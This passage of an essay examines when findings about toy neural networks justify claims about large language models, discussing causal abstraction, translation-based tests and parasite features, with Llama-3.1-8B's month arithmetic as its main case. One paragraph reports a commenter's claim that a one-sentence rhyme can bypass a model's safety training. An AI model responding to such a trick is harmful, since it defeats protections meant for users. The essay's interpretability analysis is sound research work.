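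They respond to several sceptical arguments. One is that decades of work have not produced a theory. They reply that successful deep learning is recent and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another is that the solvable networks are too primitive, to which they reply that theories of small parts of the process are already useful, as the work on learning rates shows. Both replies are fair, but a theory that predicts the best learning rate may still do very little to explain what a model has learned.

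Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, want to use renormalisation to study a network's internal features and to give interpretability tools limits on how much the discarded details could affect the result. In one of their examples, a sparse autoencoder's single feature for scientists splits into separate ones for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer as the number of latents increases, so the number of latents acts a little like the resolution of a microscope. They do not claim that modern networks are renormalisable in the strict sense, and they leave open what should count as scale, which parts of a network are close together, and how far universality classes constrain a model's behaviour.

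A forum essay, *Interpretability through two lenses*, is more hopeful about universal laws, such as a hypothetical second law of thermodynamics for language models. A commenter objects that a one-sentence rhyme can get round a model's safety training, and that a quantity averaged over millions of parameters would not reveal this. The author replies that such a law would be a general guide, like the impossibility of perpetual motion, and that studying features and circuits remains useful.

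The commenter is right that a theory of averages can be correct but no help with a particular failure. Knowing a magnet's critical exponents does not let us predict which way a particular spin will point. Similarly, a theory that predicted the loss of every language model would not explain why Llama-3.1-8B goes through the number 14 to get from August to February.

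## What would justify the step from a toy network to a large one?

An engineer can use a narrow network to choose a learning rate for a wide one if the best rate is about the same for both, regardless of what either network has learned. A researcher who uses a small network to explain how Llama works out that February is six months after August needs different evidence, because the explanation is a claim about the steps inside Llama. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about what that evidence should be, especially about whether the two networks must have the same working parts or only respond to changes in the same way.

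### Parts or counterfactuals

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a large network as biologists study an organism. They should divide it into components with particular functions, locate these components and manipulate them to find out how they work together to produce the network's behaviour. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. It would classify an apple as a phone if somebody stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this, but it made sense once researchers found units in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

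Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the demand more exact. On their definition, an explanation must give the intermediate results at each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that these match the network's own activations. The clock algorithm would therefore be an unfaithful explanation of a network that uses the pizza algorithm, even if both give the right answer to every sum.

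By these standards a toy network cannot explain a large one on its own, because its parts are not the large network's parts. It can only suggest what to look for. The modal justification, which follows from Rice's account, requires only that the two networks share a counterfactual pattern over a stated range of changes, and they may do so for different reasons.

A modal justification requires less than Kästner and Crook want, but how much less depends on the range of changes the shared pattern must cover. The clock and pizza networks share a pattern if it covers only changes to the input, but not if it also covers changes inside the networks. If the pattern must cover enough internal changes, the justification will require much of what Kästner and Crook want.

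The mechanistic demand can also be met at a coarser level than individual neurons. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that a network has no single true division into parts, just as biologists can explain the same animal by its organs, cells or molecules. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. "Add the numbers, then convert the sum into a month" is one such division of Llama's computation, and another network could share it without having neurons that correspond to Llama's.

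### How strong is the link to the target?

The philosopher Emily Sullivan treats machine-learning models themselves as toy models, but the targets she considers are things in the world, such as skin cancer, rather than other networks. A network that classifies photographs of moles works on shrunken images and may rely on features unrelated to the causes of cancer. Sullivan thinks the main obstacle to learning about cancer from such a network is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target. She considers this a bigger obstacle than the network's dissimilarity to its target or the difficulty of seeing how the network works. While link uncertainty remains high, the network provides only a how-possibly explanation.

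The same is true when the target is another network. Nanda and colleagues understand their small network unusually well, but evidence about Llama has to come from Llama itself. Interpretability researchers have a great advantage over doctors in getting such evidence, because they can delete a few of Llama's neurons, run the same prompt again and then restore the neurons.

Andrés Páez makes a similar comparison between toy models and surrogates, which are simple models, such as short lists of rules, that people use to understand an opaque one. A surrogate's target is another model, so it is closer to our case. But people usually build a surrogate by fitting it to the opaque model's outputs, so agreement between the two models' outputs is weak evidence about how the opaque model works. LIME, a popular method, fits a linear surrogate to show which features of an input mattered for a particular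 classification. Kästner and Crook point out that it does not let people predict how the system will behave in new contexts. Nobody fits a toy network to Llama, so if a toy correctly predicts what happens inside Llama, fitting cannot explain the success.

### Changing and translating inside a network

The theory of causal abstraction states the modal demand as an exact condition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to say when a system such as a brain or a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Changing the network and then translating the result must always give the same answer as translating the change and then making it in the algorithm. The pendulum formula had to meet the same condition, but with a margin of error. Causal abstraction also has an approximate version, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve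 Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes as a match up to a quantified error.

One of the tasks that Geiger and colleagues discuss presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a yes, while two diamonds and a smile with a frown get a no. An obvious algorithm uses three variables:

- P is 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it does not.
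- Q is 1 if the second pair matches and 0 if it does not.
- R, the answer, is 1 (yes) if P and Q are equal and 0 (no) if they differ.

Now imagine a network with two hidden units, u and v, and an output y:

u = P + Q, v = Q − P, y = 1 − |v|.

Neither hidden unit corresponds to P or Q alone, but we can recover both, because P = (u − v)/2 and Q = (u + v)/2. The output y translates directly into R.

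Suppose that the first pair matches and the second does not. Then u is 1, v is −1 and the output is 0. To change Q to 1 without changing P, we have to set u to 2 and v to 0, and the output becomes 1. In the algorithm, changing Q to 1 also makes R equal to 1. The two agree from every starting point:

| P, Q at the start | u, v, y at the start | Change | u, v, y afterwards | R in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
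| 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | Q becomes 0 | 1, −1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, −1, 0 | Q becomes 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Q becomes 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | Q becomes 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 |

Changes to P work in the same way, but changing a single unit generally does not. If u stays at 1 and we set v to 0, P and Q both equal one half, which has no meaning in the algorithm.

P and Q are u and v rotated by 45 degrees and rescaled. Real networks can also need a rotation. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers who trained a network on the pairs task could not find separate sets of units for the algorithm's variables, but found the variables after rotating the space of activations. They used distributed alignment search, in which a program adjusts the rotation until copying a variable from one input to another has the effect that the algorithm predicts.

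### When the translation does the work

Because we are free to choose the translation, a network can pass the test without following the algorithm's steps. Another network for the pairs task could have a unit, p, that is 1 if the first pair matches, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another unit, r, computes the final answer in one step from all four objects, and the output copies r. This network never separately computes whether the second pair matches. It still passes the test if we translate p as P and say that Q is 1 whenever p and r are equal. For instance, when P is 1 and Q is 0, p is 1 and r is 0. "Change Q to 1" then translates into setting r to 1, and the output becomes 1, as the algorithm requires, but only because we have overwritten the answer. Geiger and colleagues give a larger version of this example.

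Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs leave the network in different states, which lets a sufficiently complicated translation recover the input from the network's state. The translation can then run the algorithm itself and select a new state that leads to the required output.

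They also tried this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. An untrained model cannot do this, yet the interventions had the predicted effect 100 per cent of the time when the translation was flexible enough. Simpler translations were enough as training progressed. The complexity of the translation may therefore be more informative than its existence.

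An obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. This would exclude the contrived network above, because no linear function of p and r gives the right value of Q in all four cases. However, this remedy assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that do not, although they knew of no nonlinearly stored variable in a large pretrained language model.

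Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that has an extra unit for the gender of a sentence's subject. No later part of the model uses this unit. Its value, g, is 3 for "the woman" and −3 for "the man". Another quantity, s, makes the next verb plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so s is −1 in both sentences. A rotation by 45 degrees turns g + s into a single variable. This sum is 2 for the woman and −4 for the man, so copying it from her sentence into his raises it by 6. The rotation divides the increase equally between g and s, so s rises from −1 to 2 and the man gets a plural verb. Gender therefore appears to control the verb, although the model never uses it to do so.

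Sutter and colleagues found such a "parasite feature" for gender and verbs in a real language model, Pythia-1b. That feature was implausible to begin with, but they found another for a variable that researchers had seriously proposed: the 1 carried to the tens column when adding numbers such as 27 and 64. If Llama-3.1-8B has a variable for this, copying its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a variable using rotations alone, but they did using a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions.

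They then removed those two dimensions from the layer's activations. Llama's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, so this does not rule out that Llama uses the two dimensions. But the same method could also use the presence or absence of a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10, whereas a genuine carry into the tens column changes the answer by exactly 10.

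Geiger and colleagues instead accept that even a contrived translation shows that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since it gives researchers control over the output. But they think not every such implementation explains much, because researchers usually want to know what a network will do with inputs they have not tried. Suppose a child passes the pairs test with shapes and faces. If she judges each pair and then compares the results, she should also pass with shapes and arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. A translation contrived to fit the old examples gives no reason to expect similar success on new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which locating variables with linear translations helped to predict how a language model would do on variants of a task, such as judging whether a price in Turkish lira lies between two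 amounts.

Both responses bring the modal justification closer to the mechanistic one. A translation is likely to work for new inputs only if it picks out something the network itself uses, and checking this takes the kind of work Kästner and Crook recommend. Even then, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between two models is not unique, so one successful translation does not rule out others.

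### A test in five steps

These considerations suggest a test for any claim that a large network works like a toy one:

1. State the shared pattern, including the translation, the range of changes and the error allowed.
2. Use the toy to predict what a change inside the large network would do, and choose a change for which rival accounts predict something else. Matching answers cannot settle the matter, because they are usually what made the toy look relevant in the first place.
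3. Make the change.
4. Repeat the experiment while varying what the toy leaves out, such as the wording of the question, its subject and the model. Trott's axes may help to locate the corresponding parts in another model.
5. Look for the point at which the match breaks down.

The mistaken claim that Llama-3.1-8B adds months modulo 12, as a small network would, illustrates the test. One month after February and ten months after May are both March, but the ordinary sums are 3 (2 + 1) and 15 (5 + 10). If Llama added modulo 12, both questions should produce the same intermediate result, and copying either one into an unrelated sum should have the same effect. If Llama computes ordinary sums, copying the first result should produce 3 and copying the second should produce 15.

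Feucht and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on questions that added 1 to 24 months. Questions with the same answer but different ordinary sums always produced different numbers, so the claim fails at the third step.

A weaker claim fits the evidence better. Llama may share with the small networks only the use of several circles to add, and convert the sum into a month afterwards. If so, moving a sum to a new position on these circles should change the month accordingly. Feucht and colleagues located the circles with probes, which are simple formulas for reading a quantity from the activations. They fitted the probes only to plain sums, then used them to alter Llama's activations during other questions. For "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7, and changing it to 6 should turn July into June. These changes shifted the answers towards the predicted ones for months, weekdays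 and hours.

This is good evidence of generalisation, because the translation came from plain sums but was tested on questions about time. Deleting the 28 addition neurons ruins Llama's arithmetic, so the claim also passes the check on which the carry variable did badly. But Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to get the effect, which they take as a sign that the circles may not fully override the rest of the computation.

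At the fourth step, the 28 neurons also mattered for wordings that Feucht and colleagues had not used to find them. The researchers tested only Llama-3.1-8B, so the claim is still limited to that model.

For questions that add no more than one full cycle, Llama gets 82 per cent right for months, 92 for weekdays and 97 for hours. Most of its errors occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. This fits the earlier evidence that Llama goes wrong in converting the sum rather than in adding. Neither the small networks nor Feucht and colleagues explain how it does the conversion. Their list of neurons is also probably incomplete. When they deleted all the neurons in the layer that were not on the list, Llama made new errors, mostly in sums of two large numbers. They did not test questions that count backwards, such as four months before July, or ask how far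 apart two months are.

### Are toy problems too easy?

Some critics object that researchers choose toy problems because they are solvable, so toy work leaves out whatever makes large networks hard to understand. Modular addition, for example, has one right answer for every input and a short formula that produces it. No such formula exists for whether a summary is fair, and a language model's way of judging fairness may have no short description. The critics add that a piece of a network may behave differently in isolation than in context, and that after several years toy work should have led to tools that can compete with other methods.

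The objection is serious for what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that neural networks learn when they generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without this principle. Success with toy networks is weak evidence for it, because researchers picked tasks where they expected to find an understandable algorithm. The work on Llama is somewhat better evidence, since nobody built Llama to do arithmetic, but the researchers still chose which of its abilities to study.

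Researchers who defend toy work reply that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict, and that solving toy problems has often led to theories that later helped with real ones. Critics can accept this and still doubt that toy work does more than other research to make AI safe. The historical examples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people tend to remember the toy problems that led to useful theories.

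A better defence is that researchers can use toy networks to test the methods they apply to large ones. For example, the extra unit for gender has no outgoing connections, so we know that the model does not use it, and any method that indicates otherwise is faulty. Nobody could be so sure about a direction in Llama's activations. A toy can reveal a faulty method even if it shares no counterfactual pattern with a language model.

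The history of the Ising model supports both sides. In the 1920s Ising could solve the model only for a single line of spins. He found no phase transition there, though that was what physicists wanted to explain, and he wrongly concluded that there would be none in three dimensions either. The renormalisation formula for a line, K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K, shows why the transition is missing in one dimension. Starting from a coupling of 1, it gives 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11, and however strong the coupling is at first, it shrinks towards zero. Onsager's exact solution in two dimensions, which was still a toy by most standards, did have a phase transition. The result depends on the number of dimensions, which Ising was unable to vary.
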